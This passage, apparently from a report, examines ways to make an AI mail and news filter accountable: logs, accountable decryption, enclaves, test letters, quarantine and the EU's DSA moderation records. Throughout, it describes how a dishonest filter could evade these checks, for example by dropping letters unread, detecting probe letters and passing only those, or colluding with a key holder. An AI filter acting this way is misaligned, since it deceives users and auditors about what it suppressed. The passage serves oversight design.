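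The carrier could instead fill a limited list at random, one of the methods Thiery and colleagues mention for transactions. Suppose 9,000 junk messages arrive with the day's 1,000 ordinary items, and the carriers can list only 1,000 of the 10,000. Each item then has a 10 percent chance of being listed. If the filter silently drops 30 ordinary items, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of them is on a list.

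Random lists expose omissions only if the filter has to finish its log before it sees the lists. Otherwise, it can log the roughly three listed drops and leave out the other 27. The filter would have to send the client a signed summary of the hour's log before the carriers release their lists. In Ethereum, the lists come first, because a builder has to know which transactions to include. The order matters less with full lists, since the filter has to account for every item anyway.

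Carriers cannot list everything that a filter considers. Suppose the user asks for news about a local election, and the filter reads ten articles and shows three. Nobody sent the other seven to the user, so no carrier can list them. If the filter had to fetch pages through a separate program on the user's device, that program would list the seven rejected articles, but not an eleventh that the filter chose not to open. A publisher can number its articles and give subscribers a list, so the client can make the filter account for every article in a subscription. An open web search has no such list, so the filter could bias the results by never looking at certain sites.

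The batch rule handles items with no identifiable sender better than receipts do. An anonymous tip may leave no one to give a receipt to, and a bounce from a fraud with a forged address could go to a stranger. The carrier can still list either item by the hash of the message it handed to the filter, so the filter has to log the drop and no stranger is contacted. But no sender will challenge the decision, so a wrongly dropped tip stays hidden unless the user or an auditor reads its log entry.

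## Making the filter unable to read an item until it is logged

The batch rule lets a filter read a letter before having to account for it. Arrival entries have a related weakness, because outsiders cannot verify that the filter wrote the entry before it read the letter. Research on encryption offers a way to make the filter log an item before reading it. Items arrive encrypted, and a key holder separate from the filter releases the key to each item only after seeing proof that the item's arrival is in the log. The system's design would then keep the log complete, without depending on somebody noticing a gap later.

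Nobody seems to have published a version of this for a personal AI filter. The version described here is extrapolated from designs for supervising decryption, protecting stolen laptops and recording logins.

### A locked letter and a separate key

Suppose the clinic's mail reaches the user's mail provider, and the provider does the encrypting. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The provider encrypts the letter with a fresh random key. It then encrypts that key so that only the key holder can recover it, and sends both to the filter. The filter now has a locked letter and a locked key.
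2. The filter writes an arrival entry that contains the hash of the locked key and the time.
3. The log adds the entry and returns a new signed summary, an inclusion proof for the entry, and a consistency proof that starts from the last summary the key holder accepted.
4. The filter sends the locked key to the key holder, together with the summary and the two proofs.
5. The key holder hashes the locked key, confirms that the log contains an entry for it, and confirms that the log has only grown since the last request. If both checks succeed, it unlocks the key, returns it to the filter and remembers the new summary.
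6. The filter opens the letter, judges it and logs an outcome.

The key holder handles only the key and never receives the letter. The filter has to put the arrival on record before it can find out what the letter contains. If *Read* is the set of items whose content the filter has read, and *Arrivals* is the set of items with an arrival entry, an honest key holder guarantees

*Read* ⊆ *Arrivals*.

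The filter can't read an item until its arrival is logged, so every item it judges by content has an arrival entry. The filter may still fail to log the outcome, but anyone checking the log can then see an arrival entry with no outcome.

On the example day, the filter silently drops 30 of 1,000 items. If it read all 30 first, the log has 1,000 arrivals and 970 outcomes, and an auditor can list the 30 open entries. If it recognised ten by the sender's address and dropped them unread, the log has only 990 arrivals, and the auditor finds 20 open entries and no trace of the other ten.

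This scheme is compatible with Zhao's proof that a filter cannot certify its own log, because the filter doesn't control the key holder. If the key holder withholds each key until the item is logged, a filter that has read the clinic's letter can no longer present the same log as a filter that never received it, though a filter that dropped the letter unread still can.

### Accountable decryption

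The idea of tying a key to a log entry goes back at least a decade. In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) starts from an arrangement he had with his parents as a teenager. When he went out, he wrote down where he would be and left it in a sealed envelope. They could open it if he failed to come home, and if he came back on time he could see that they hadn't.

With ordinary encryption, someone who holds both a file and its key can read the file without leaving any sign. Ryan therefore puts the key in a small hardware device that never releases it. The device decrypts a file only when given proof that the request is in an append-only log, and it verifies that the log extends the version it last checked. People who encrypted the files can then search the log for requests to decrypt them.

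The device's operator could still show the device one version of the log and the users another. To let users detect this, the device also signs the log's current root hash together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as a hash of random numbers the users have just supplied. The fresh value proves that the signature is recent, and the users can check whether the signed root fits the log they see. A personal filter's display client could run the same check by sending the key holder a random number every hour.

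The operator can also refuse to let users see the log or query the device. Ryan advises users who are denied access to assume the agreement has broken down. This seems right for a filter too, since an operator with nothing to hide has little reason to block the user's client from reaching the key holder for long.

Ryan's paper is an informal sketch and reports no measurements. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) state the guarantee exactly in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*. If an honest user encrypts a secret and someone else later learns it, the user will find a request to decrypt that secret in the log, provided the user can reach the log and its proofs are valid. Cheval and colleagues modelled the protocol, including its Merkle tree, in ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols automatically. They describe the result as the first formal verification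 to represent the tree precisely.

In their version, several trustees share the decryption key, and some minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Each trustee is an automatic process that stores only its share of the key, a signing key and the last root hash it saw. The guarantee holds even if the log's maintainer is dishonest, but it requires honest trustees, because the proof assumes that they decrypt if and only if the log proofs are valid.

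*DECIM* (Yu, Ryan and Cremers, 2017) applies the same principle to detecting intruders in messaging. Uses of a key have to go into an append-only log, so the key's owner can discover that someone else has been using it.

### Keypad

*Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) describes a working system designed to show the owner of a stolen laptop which files the thief has opened. The system encrypts each file with its own key and keeps the keys on a remote server. Whenever a program opens a file, the server records the request before sending the key. A thief who moves the disk to another machine still has to request the keys from the server.

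Any protected file opened after the theft is guaranteed to have at least one entry in the server's log, provided the server is honest and secure, as Geambasu and colleagues assume. To limit what the server's operator can learn, one service can hold the keys and receive only meaningless file numbers, while a second, run by another company, stores the file names but receives no record of when the files are opened.

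Keypad also has a way to keep the entries accurate. A thief might block the message that registers a file's new name, and later tell the server that a tax return was an unimportant download. Keypad prevents this with identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as the public key. When the owner renames a file, Keypad locks it using the new name as the public key. The server can produce the matching decryption key only from the same name, so the thief has to supply the true name to read the file.

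A mail provider could lock the clinic's letter with a label that gives the sender and the time of arrival. The filter would then have to log the correct label to open the letter, and couldn't record it as an advertisement from a shop. But the label would also reveal the sender before the filter opened the letter, which is often enough for the filter to drop it unread. A random serial number avoids this if the provider keeps a private list of which number belongs to which sender.

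Compiling the Apache web server on a fast local network took 2.8 percent longer with Keypad than with the ordinary encrypted file system it extends. With a delay of 300 milliseconds for each exchange with the server, typical of mobile networks at the time, it took 2.7 times as long. But the compilation involved 75,744 reads and writes, whereas a filter that receives 1,000 items a day needs only 1,000 keys. Even at 300 milliseconds each, fetching them would add five minutes of waiting over the day.

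To reach those speeds, Keypad had to keep recently used keys in the laptop's memory for up to 100 seconds. In a 12-day trial by one of its developers, that setting would have left about 38 keys in memory at any moment. A thief who took the laptop while it was running could extract them and open those files without a new log entry. The laptop's owner therefore has to treat every file logged in the 100 seconds before the theft as exposed. A filter can avoid this loophole if every item has its own key. If the provider used one key for a whole conversation, the filter could log the first message and read the rest without logging them.

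Keypad also lets the owner's phone stand in for the server when the laptop has no internet connection. The phone supplies keys over Bluetooth and records each use. A user's phone might similarly hold the keys for a filter. One advantage is that the user has no motive to help the filter hide letters, but the filter would have to wait whenever the phone was switched off.

### Larch

If Keypad's two services pooled their records, they could see which files the owner opened and when. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents larch, a system that avoids this. Larch records every login to a user's accounts, even if an intruder has taken over the user's computer. The service that keeps the log cannot log in itself or find out which websites the user visits.

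Larch splits each login secret in two. If the secret is 42, for example, larch might pick the random number 77 for the user's computer and give the log service 65. The two add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Nobody can learn anything about the secret from either number alone. At each login, the computer and the log service do a calculation together without showing each other their halves. The computer gets what the website needs, and the log service gets a record of the website's name, encrypted so that only the user can read it. The login fails unless the computer proves that the record is correct.

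The cost depends heavily on the type of login. Dauterman and colleagues measured it with 20 accounts that use one-time codes and 128 that use passwords:

| Type of login | Time at login | Data exchanged | Server cost of 10 million logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key or passkey | 150 ms | 1.73 MiB | $19 to $38 |
| One-time code from an app | 91 ms, plus 1.23 s of preparation | 65 MiB | about $18,000 to $33,000 |
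| Password | 74 ms | 3.25 KiB | about $2.50 to $5 |

If the log service goes down or refuses to take part, the user can't log in. Dauterman and colleagues suggest spreading the service over several providers to reduce that risk. An intruder who steals passwords or the secrets behind one-time codes from the website itself can log in without the log service. An intruder who gets into an account once can often add a new password or switch off the extra protection, so larch guarantees a record of only the first break-in to each account. A filter with permission to change the mailbox's settings could similarly bypass the log by having later mail forwarded along a route where nobody encrypts it.

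### Dropping a letter without opening it

Encryption does not stop the filter from discarding a message unread. The message's sender, size and arrival time remain visible, and so, often, does the subject line of an ordinary encrypted email. An operator who wants to suppress one political campaign may need only its address.

The provider could hide most of this by encrypting the sender and subject along with the text and padding every letter to the same length. Campaigns send the same letter to thousands of people, so without padding the operator could subscribe, measure its own copy and drop every locked letter of that size.

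With all of it hidden, the filter can only drop letters at random. If 30 of the day's 1,000 items came from the campaign and the filter discarded 100, it would remove about three of the campaign's letters and about 97 others. This is a poor way to censor anyone, but timing may still help the operator if the campaign always sends its letters at nine in the morning.

Hiding the sender until an item is logged would also make more work for honest filters. At present a filter can reject mail from a known source of fraud without reading the contents, but it would then have to log, unlock and read every piece of junk mail.

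Whoever encrypts a letter sees it first and can remove it before it reaches the filter or the log. Encryption therefore achieves almost nothing when one company runs both the mail service and the filter. Senders could encrypt their own letters, as the users in Ryan's design do, but then every clinic and newsletter would need suitable software. An independent provider could also count the letters it encrypts, which is the simplest form of the carriers' lists. If it had encrypted 1,000 letters and the log showed 990 arrivals, the user would know that the filter had discarded ten unopened.

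### When the key holder helps the filter

A dishonest key holder could release keys without asking for proof of logging, and the filter could then read and drop unlogged letters. Splitting the key among five trustees, any three of whom can unlock a letter, makes this harder because the operator would have to corrupt three of them. It also allows letters to be unlocked when one or two trustees are unavailable. If each trustee is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, fewer than three will be available about 0.001 percent of the time. If all five were required, letters could not be unlocked about 5 percent of the time.

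The key holder could instead run in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the machine's owner and everything else on the machine. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a system, Portex, in *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*. They point out that enclaves have repeatedly proved vulnerable, so they also consider what happens when one fails.

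In Portex, the enclave supplies only part of each decryption key, and the user who requested the key completes it with a secret random number. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and ask for keys. The enclave has failed if an inspector gets a working key that isn't in the log, or if the log has an entry but the inspector gets no key. A compromised enclave could still secretly create a complete key. That key would differ from the one made with the user's random number, so anyone who found it would have evidence against the enclave.

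For a filter, the worrying case is an operator who has broken into the enclave. The secret keys then never have to leave the operator's own computers, and the enclave can keep treating the inspectors correctly. Portex makes some failures visible, but it doesn't reliably catch a key holder and a filter that work together.

The delay is too short for a reader to notice. Li and colleagues report that decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log. The separate steps they timed, including the signed messages between the parties, add up to more than 60 milliseconds.

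### Running the filter in an enclave

The filter could itself run in an enclave, which would let outsiders use remote attestation to check what program is reading the mail. When a program is loaded into an enclave, the processor computes a hash of it. On request, the processor signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the client compares the hash with the one it expects.

The client needs to know which hash to expect. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) pairs attestation with an append-only log. Each enclave keeps its own copy of the log, and a client queries all the enclaves and checks that their answers match. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies attestation to routers, which pass people's requests on to AI models and can read them on the way. Its verifier accepts a running program only if the operator has signed the source code, the source is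 in a public log, and anyone who builds the source gets a program with the attested hash. An attacker's chance of fooling an honest verifier is then at most the sum of the chances of forging the signature, finding two programs with the same hash, and cheating the log, each of which is very small.

Apple uses the same principle in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the hashes of its server software in an append-only log. The phone encrypts each request so that only a server whose attested software is in that log can read it. This rule is much like the browser's rule for certificates, except that the phone withholds data instead of rejecting it.

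A mail provider could encrypt letters directly to an enclave running a publicly logged filter program. The program would log each arrival, wait for the receipt, judge the letter and log the outcome. Its code for these steps can be short enough for an auditor to read and confirm that it never drops a letter without logging it. Attestation can also establish that the filter uses a particular AI model, but nobody can tell from the model's billions of numbers whether it treats the campaign fairly.

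The operator still controls what reaches the enclave. It can delete a locked letter on the way in, and the attested program cannot detect this even when it works exactly as published. Kamimura makes a similar point about attested hardware and unlogged requests. An operator might also let the enclave judge a letter and then restart it from an earlier saved state, as if the letter had never arrived. That fails if the program waits for an outside log's receipt before it judges anything, because the arrival entry survives the restart.

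Attestation depends on the hardware being secure. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory and break the protection of widely used enclaves from Intel and AMD. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running in an enclave. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explicitly assumes in its security argument that this cannot happen.

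Manufacturers generally do not promise that these enclaves will resist physical attacks. This is a serious weakness for a filter, because the operator is the main suspect and may own the building where the hardware is kept. It may be acceptable to a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers.

### Proving what the model decided

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator would first publish a hash that fixes the filter's model and rules. For the clinic's letter, the operator would then prove that the model with this hash, given a letter with a specified hash, produced the decision "drop". The verifier would not see the letter or learn how the model works.

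Such a proof would stop the operator from overriding the model by hand and blaming the model for it. Nobody would have to rerun the model, so it wouldn't matter that a language model may not give the same answer twice, as long as the operator fixed the source of the model's random choices in advance. The proof couldn't show that the decision was good, because a model that mistakes a clinic for a fraudster can also be proved to have made that decision.

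Producing these proofs still takes far too much computation for routine use. Larch uses zero-knowledge proofs to check log records. When Dauterman and colleagues tried a proof system that keeps proofs small, verification took 8 milliseconds, but producing the proof took about four seconds on one processor core, and it covered only some hashing. A large language model performs billions of operations for every word it reads or writes. Researchers have produced proofs for models with billions of parameters, but in results published up to 2025 this typically took minutes, while running the model takes about a second.

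At ten minutes a proof, proving all of a day's 1,000 items would take one machine almost a week. An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the operator had committed to all its decisions. Proving 100 of the 1,000 would take about 17 hours. If the operator had overridden the model on 30 items, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

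Even a free and instant proof would cover only the letters that the operator chose to put through the model. The operator could prove 970 decisions and leave out the other 30 letters. To rule that out, the proof would have to refer to somebody else's list of arrivals. For example, it could show that the model had judged every item on a list signed by the mail provider, which would make the proof as complete as that list.

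## Testing the filter from outside and keeping dropped items within reach

The schemes for a complete log all depend on somebody other than the filter's operator, such as a mail provider that lists what it delivered or a key holder that withholds keys. If nobody will do that work, an auditor can still estimate how often letters vanish by sending test letters, and users can recover dropped letters if the filter moves them to a folder instead of deleting them. This may even be more useful to most users than a complete log, since a patient who misses a clinic's letter needs the letter more than a record that it disappeared.

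### Sending test letters

An auditor can recruit volunteers who use the filter and send them test letters, or probes, at irregular times. The probes look like the volunteers' ordinary mail, such as appointment reminders, newsletters and fundraising appeals. After the deadline for logging outcomes, the volunteers' software checks whether each probe appears on the screen or in the filter log. If it appears in neither, the filter probably dropped it without logging it. The probe might also have been lost in delivery, so the auditor sends a copy of each one to an unfiltered account with the same mail provider. The filter passes the test if it logs a probe as dropped, even if it was wrong to drop it.

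On the example day, the filter silently drops 30 of 1,000 items, or 3 percent. If it treats probes like other mail, each probe has a 97 percent chance of being on the screen or in the log. For 100 independent probes, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Lower rates take many more probes to detect:

| Share of items silently dropped | Probes needed for a 95% chance that at least one goes missing |
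|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same table, an auditor who sends 299 probes and finds them all can be 95 percent confident that the filter silently drops less than 1 percent of items. At 1,000 items a day, it could still be dropping almost ten, and nobody would know which ones. A complete log, checked against an independent record of arrivals, would account for each one. Missing probes also give only a rough estimate of the rate. Three missing out of 100 is compatible with any true rate between about 0.6 and 8.5 percent.

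The arithmetic assumes that the probes are independent. If the auditor sends the same reminder 100 times, the filter will probably treat every copy alike, and the auditor will learn little more than from sending it once. The result is also an average over the volunteers, so it can miss an operator who stops letters from reaching one journalist but handles everyone else's mail honestly. To detect that, the auditor would have to send the probes to that journalist. A hundred probes in a day would be conspicuous, but at three or four a day the auditor could send them all in about a month.

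Regulators already use outside tests to check what companies report about themselves. The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in 2026, partly because Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*. In the Commission's mystery shopping exercise, many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys posed medium to high risks. Because mystery shopping only tests what a company lets through, an auditor has to supply the items to test what a filter removes.

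### How a dishonest filter can pass

The 30 silent drops might all be letters from one political campaign. If none of the probes comes from that campaign, the filter can account for every probe, and the auditor will find no silent drops even with 100,000 probes. The 95 percent figure holds only if the filter loses probes at the same rate as other mail.

An auditor who suspects political bias can send the same appeal in the name of each party and compare the outcomes. But mail providers verify which domain a message comes from, so a convincing test message in a campaign's name needs the campaign's cooperation. The auditor also has to guess which senders to test. If the filter suppresses one sender out of 5,000, the auditor would have to test most of them to have a good chance of including that one. The suppressed sender is better placed because it can check on its own messages, especially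 if it holds signed receipts for them.

An operator can also program the filter to let suspected probes through. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years with software that detected test conditions and reduced the car's pollution until the test was over. A filter might detect that the sender has no history, or that several volunteers received similar text. If it recognises 80 of 100 probes, only 20 test its ordinary behaviour, and the chance of catching a 3 percent drop rate falls from 95 to 46 percent. The filter can act on a guess, since letting through a few real letters that look like probes does the operator little harm.

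Real letters therefore make better probes. A clinic, a bank and a few newsletters could tell the auditor what they had sent the volunteers as part of their normal business, and nothing about those letters would mark them as a test.

### Delivering a random share unfiltered

A mail provider could use any letter to test the filter. It would pick, say, 2 percent of arrivals at random, give them to the filter with all the others, and send a copy of each straight to the display client. As long as the provider keeps its choice secret until the filter has finished its log, the filter can't treat these letters differently. On the example day, the client receives about 20 copies. The chance that they include at least one of the 30 silent drops is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Over a week of such days, the chance is almost 99 percent.

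Random copies also catch a filter that suppresses a single source, though slowly. If a campaign writes once a week and the filter drops every letter, the user has a 65 percent chance of receiving at least one copy within a year. If the filter does this to 500 subscribers, about ten of them will receive a copy of any given letter, so they could discover the pattern within a week by comparing notes.

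A provider that can copy 2 percent of the mail could also send the client a hash of every letter, which would expose all 30 omissions at once. Unlike a hash, a copy lets the user read the letter and judge whether the filter should have dropped it. Random delivery is therefore most useful for testing whether the filter judges well, which even a complete log doesn't show.

It also lets in some of what the filter is meant to stop. The filter drops 120 items on the example day, and two or three of them would reach the user as copies. If the aim is only to find silent drops, the client can automatically compare the copies with the log and show only those without an entry. That would be fewer than one a day on average. To check the filter's judgement, though, somebody has to read the dropped items, and if an auditor does it, private mail is exposed.

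### Quarantine instead of deletion

Most email services keep suspected junk in a separate folder for a few weeks. If a personal filter puts letters in such a quarantine folder instead of dropping them, the user can overrule it.

A filter that can delete letters can still drop them silently, even with a quarantine. It would be safer for the mail provider to keep every letter and for the filter only to attach decisions to them. The display client would then show letters with a logged decision to show them and quarantine the rest. This design is an untested extrapolation from ordinary spam folders.

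On the example day, 880 items would go to the screen and 120 to quarantine, where the client could mark the 30 that had no log entry. The operator would gain almost nothing by leaving a drop out of the log, because the letter would go to the same folder either way. The user could also open the original of any letter that the filter had shortened. Like the carriers' lists, this arrangement requires a provider independent of the filter. It does not work for a web search, where nobody stores the rejected pages for the user.

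### How often people look

A quarantine helps only people who open it, and survey results differ on how many do. In Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007), 51 percent of 1,405 American email users checked their spam folder at least once in a while, and 46 percent did so almost never or not at all. In Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer-security website, 52 percent regularly looked for wrongly filtered mail and 12 percent never did.

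The email company ZeroBounce surveyed 985 people in several countries in February 2025. According to MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox*, 76 percent checked the folder, but 25 percent checked only a few times a year. Fourteen percent never checked, which leaves a tenth of the respondents unaccounted for. The British marketing association DMA reports much more frequent checking, with 48 percent of people looking at least once a day, 29 percent weekly, 18 percent less often and 5 percent never.

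Of the four surveys, only Pew's is known to have a sample that represents a whole country, and it is almost 20 years old. Virus Bulletin's readers care about security, while ZeroBounce and the DMA both serve businesses that want people to read their emails. All four surveys rely on people's own accounts of their habits.

Suppose the clinic's letter goes into quarantine three days before the appointment. Even on the DMA's figures, only about 60 percent of people would open the folder in time. Someone who checks daily would, but someone who checks once a week has a three-in-seven chance. Those who did open it would still have to notice the letter among the others, and a weekly check means looking through 840 items if the filter holds 120 a day.

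The client could make this easier by picking five quarantined items at random each day and showing them to the user. If 30 of the 120 items did not belong in quarantine, the user would have about a 77 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. The client has to pick the items, because the operator could choose five obvious frauds.

### The risk of looking

Opening the folder also exposes the user to the messages the filter was meant to stop. In Pew's survey, 23 percent of email users had clicked a link in a spam message to get more information, and 4 percent had ordered something. Digital Trends reported that in an industry group's survey of about 800 internet users, 12 percent had replied to spam or clicked a link because the product interested them. Neither survey separates spam in the inbox from spam in a folder, where the label presumably makes people more careful. But a message that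 an AI system has written for one reader may be harder to resist than an advertisement sent to millions.

The client can reduce the risk by listing only the sender, the date and the filter's reason, and by opening the text on request with links and pictures switched off. It should not replace the letter with the filter's summary, because a biased filter could make the clinic's letter sound like fraud. Blocking replies from quarantine may help most, because a single letter contains less information than the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues tested, although they did not test single letters.

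### Europe's record of moderation decisions

The largest real case of self-reported filtering comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) explains the law's two main reporting duties. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's post or account to give that person a statement of reasons, covering the restriction, the facts and rules behind it, any use of automated tools, and ways to appeal. Article 24(5) requires the platform to also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database.

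The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3,804,771,378 statements for a 180-day period, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 active platforms, which reported 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

The statement goes to the person who posted the content, the equivalent of a letter's sender. The people who might have read the post receive nothing. Users have to know about a decision before they can contest it, and these challenges often succeed. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. This figure isn't the platforms' general error rate, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong.

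### Missing and inconsistent statements

Many of the statements contain little information. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million of them from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping submitted more than half, and 99.5 percent of its statements gave the same standard text as the facts of the case. Demotion, which makes a post harder to find without removing it, accounted for only 0.08 percent of restrictions on visibility, and only Facebook and Instagram reported any. Other platforms may have reported demotions under the category "other", which contained entries such as "Limited distribution". X submitted just 0.03 percent of all statements, but Kaushal and colleagues caution that a low count does not by itself establish a breach. An outsider would need to know how many decisions X had taken.

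The most frequently reported violation in the Commission's 180-day figures is a catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that this may partly result from the database's design, because its categories overlap and match platforms' rules poorly. The study could not determine how much of the problem comes from the design and how much from unwilling platforms.

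*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) looks for missing statements by comparing the database with the summary reports that platforms must also publish. It covers 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X also described automated moderation but labelled all its decisions as manual.

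The problems were still there about a year later, when Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European elections. The platforms' reported moderation did not change significantly around the vote. Either the platforms had made no real adjustments, or the structure of the database had hidden those adjustments.

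The summary reports also have gaps. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) found in *From Reports to Reality* that the categories of removed content in Instagram's first report added up to 71.4 million less than the stated total of 76.3 million. The total included "other violations" that the report did not break down, so the removals may well have happened, but a reader can't tell what most of them were for.

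From July 2025 the Commission required a common format for the reports, which made comparison easier. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them with the database for the second half of that year. These are their figures for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their own rules, with the last column calculated from the other two:

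| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Database as a share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.6% |
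| X | none | 20.87 | 0% |

In principle, the two counts for each platform should match. Miscategorized statements could explain some differences, but not the largest relative ones. Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million statements of any kind and X only 0.22 million, while each reported roughly 20 million actions. The platforms may also count actions differently in the two places, and Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the causes. TikTok has the largest absolute gap, almost 90 million actions.

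Late statements make the count harder to interpret. X submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Until a late statement arrives, nobody outside the platform can tell it apart from a missing one.

These comparisons can reveal a problem only when a platform's own records disagree. Trujillo and colleagues note that they could not detect actions missing from both the report and the database, or determine which of the two was more accurate. The platform writes both, so neither is an independent record. According to Trujillo and colleagues, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes checks against platforms' internal data. Marsh and Seiling report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that qualified researchers can apply for non-public data under a provision that took full effect in October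 2025. This access should help, but the platform also writes its internal data.

### Restrictions without a notice

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, posted on X about European plans to combat child sexual abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post, and X restricted his account without informing him, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reports that he found out from other users, who told him they couldn't find him. X did not tell him until January 2024 that it had wrongly associated his post with child sexual exploitation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

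An Amsterdam court awarded Mekić damages in July 2024. In *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes this was the first ruling on Article 17's duty to give reasons and on shadow banning, the practice of hiding a user's posts without telling them. Mekić was lucky that people noticed his absence, and he was determined enough to go to court. The public database could not have alerted him, because nobody can match its entries to particular users or posts.

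The Commission has begun to fine platforms under the DSA, but apparently not for missing statements. Its first fine, €120 million against X, was for misleading verification badges, an inaccessible advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to public data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). It fined Temu over its risk assessment. Meta's binding commitments in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*, from 30 November 2026, concern reports of illegal content and users' complaints.

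A published statement is also no evidence that the affected user received one. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assesses real statements from 25 platforms as records of a decision, but only the versions in the database, not those sent to users. Researchers could test whether notices arrive by publishing posts from their own accounts, asking other people to look for them, and checking whether a notice came when one disappeared. To check the database as well, they would need to find the matching entry. The platform could put the same random number in the notice and the public entry, so that the user could find the entry without revealing to anyone else whose post it was.

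## How far the check at the display can be trusted

The display condition depends on software that refuses unlogged items and a log whose receipts can be trusted. The protocol for a personal filter assumed both. Browsers have refused unlogged certificates since 2018 and have had to deal with exemptions, unfulfilled promises to log certificates, and log failures. A display client would probably face the same problems.

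### Who controls the checking software

Browsers are free to reject certificates because most certificate authorities don't control how browsers work. Google is an exception, since it makes Chrome, owns a certificate authority and runs several logs. Until April 2022, Chrome also required a receipt from a Google log. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) attributes this requirement to an early shortage of log operators. But Google could not gain much by weakening Chrome's check for its own certificates, because Firefox and Safari check the same certificates and a public website needs one that works in all three browsers.

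A filtered letter usually appears in only one program. If the company behind an AI assistant runs the filter and also makes the app that displays the user's messages, it has to enforce the rule against itself. It could ship an app that checks the receipts of most letters but skips the check for the few it has rewritten. The altered campaign letter would then appear without a log entry, and the screen would look the same as always.

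One remedy is to move the check into the phone's operating system. For certificates, Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* recommends that app developers stop checking receipts with their own code and rely on the system's check, which is available from Android 16 onwards. On Apple devices, the system checks every app's encrypted connections automatically.

An operating system could probably also refuse to display unlogged notifications, since notifications already pass through it. But inside an app's own window, it would have trouble telling a letter from a menu or from the assistant's own words. The problem is worse when an assistant does everything itself, including speaking to the patient. If it says aloud that the clinic has moved the appointment, it never hands an item to a separate display client, so no other program can refuse it.

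If the operator insists on drawing the screen, an independent program could still check the log for each item the user sees. It would need the exact text of each item from the app to compute the hash. On the example day, it could search the log for all 880 displayed items and report any without an entry. That would expose an app that had shown an unlogged letter, but only after the user had read it.

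### Exemptions and expiry dates

Firefox requires SCTs only for certificates from authorities that Mozilla has approved. Keeler confirmed in a reply to a reader that certificates from an authority added by a user or an employer need none. Chrome has the same exemption, according to its team's answer to Wang (2022) in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. The exemption is sensible because companies run private authorities for their internal systems. But anyone who can install an authority on a computer can then create a certificate for any site, and that computer's browser will accept it unlogged.

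Firefox also has settings that switch off the check for particular sites or keys, and administrators can apply them across a company. Mozilla documents a further setting with three values: 0 turns the check off, 1 makes Firefox collect statistics but refuse nothing, and 2 makes it refuse whatever fails the check.

A display client would also need exemptions. A user may not want hashes of family messages in any log, and an employer may forbid logging them for work mail. But the filter could label a rewritten letter as family mail, so the client should exempt only messages that reach it from the chat or mail service without going through the filter, and should ignore any label the filter attaches.

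The list of recognised logs creates another weakness. Google publishes the list that Chrome uses, and it forbids other software from rejecting certificates on the basis of that list. Some developers did so anyway, through ready-made code libraries, and their apps broke badly several times when Google updated the list. Google has now permanently stopped adding real logs to the copies that these libraries download, and the logs already there will close one by one. Google estimates that real logs will be unable to provide the receipts these libraries require for any certificate that expires on or after 1 July 2027.

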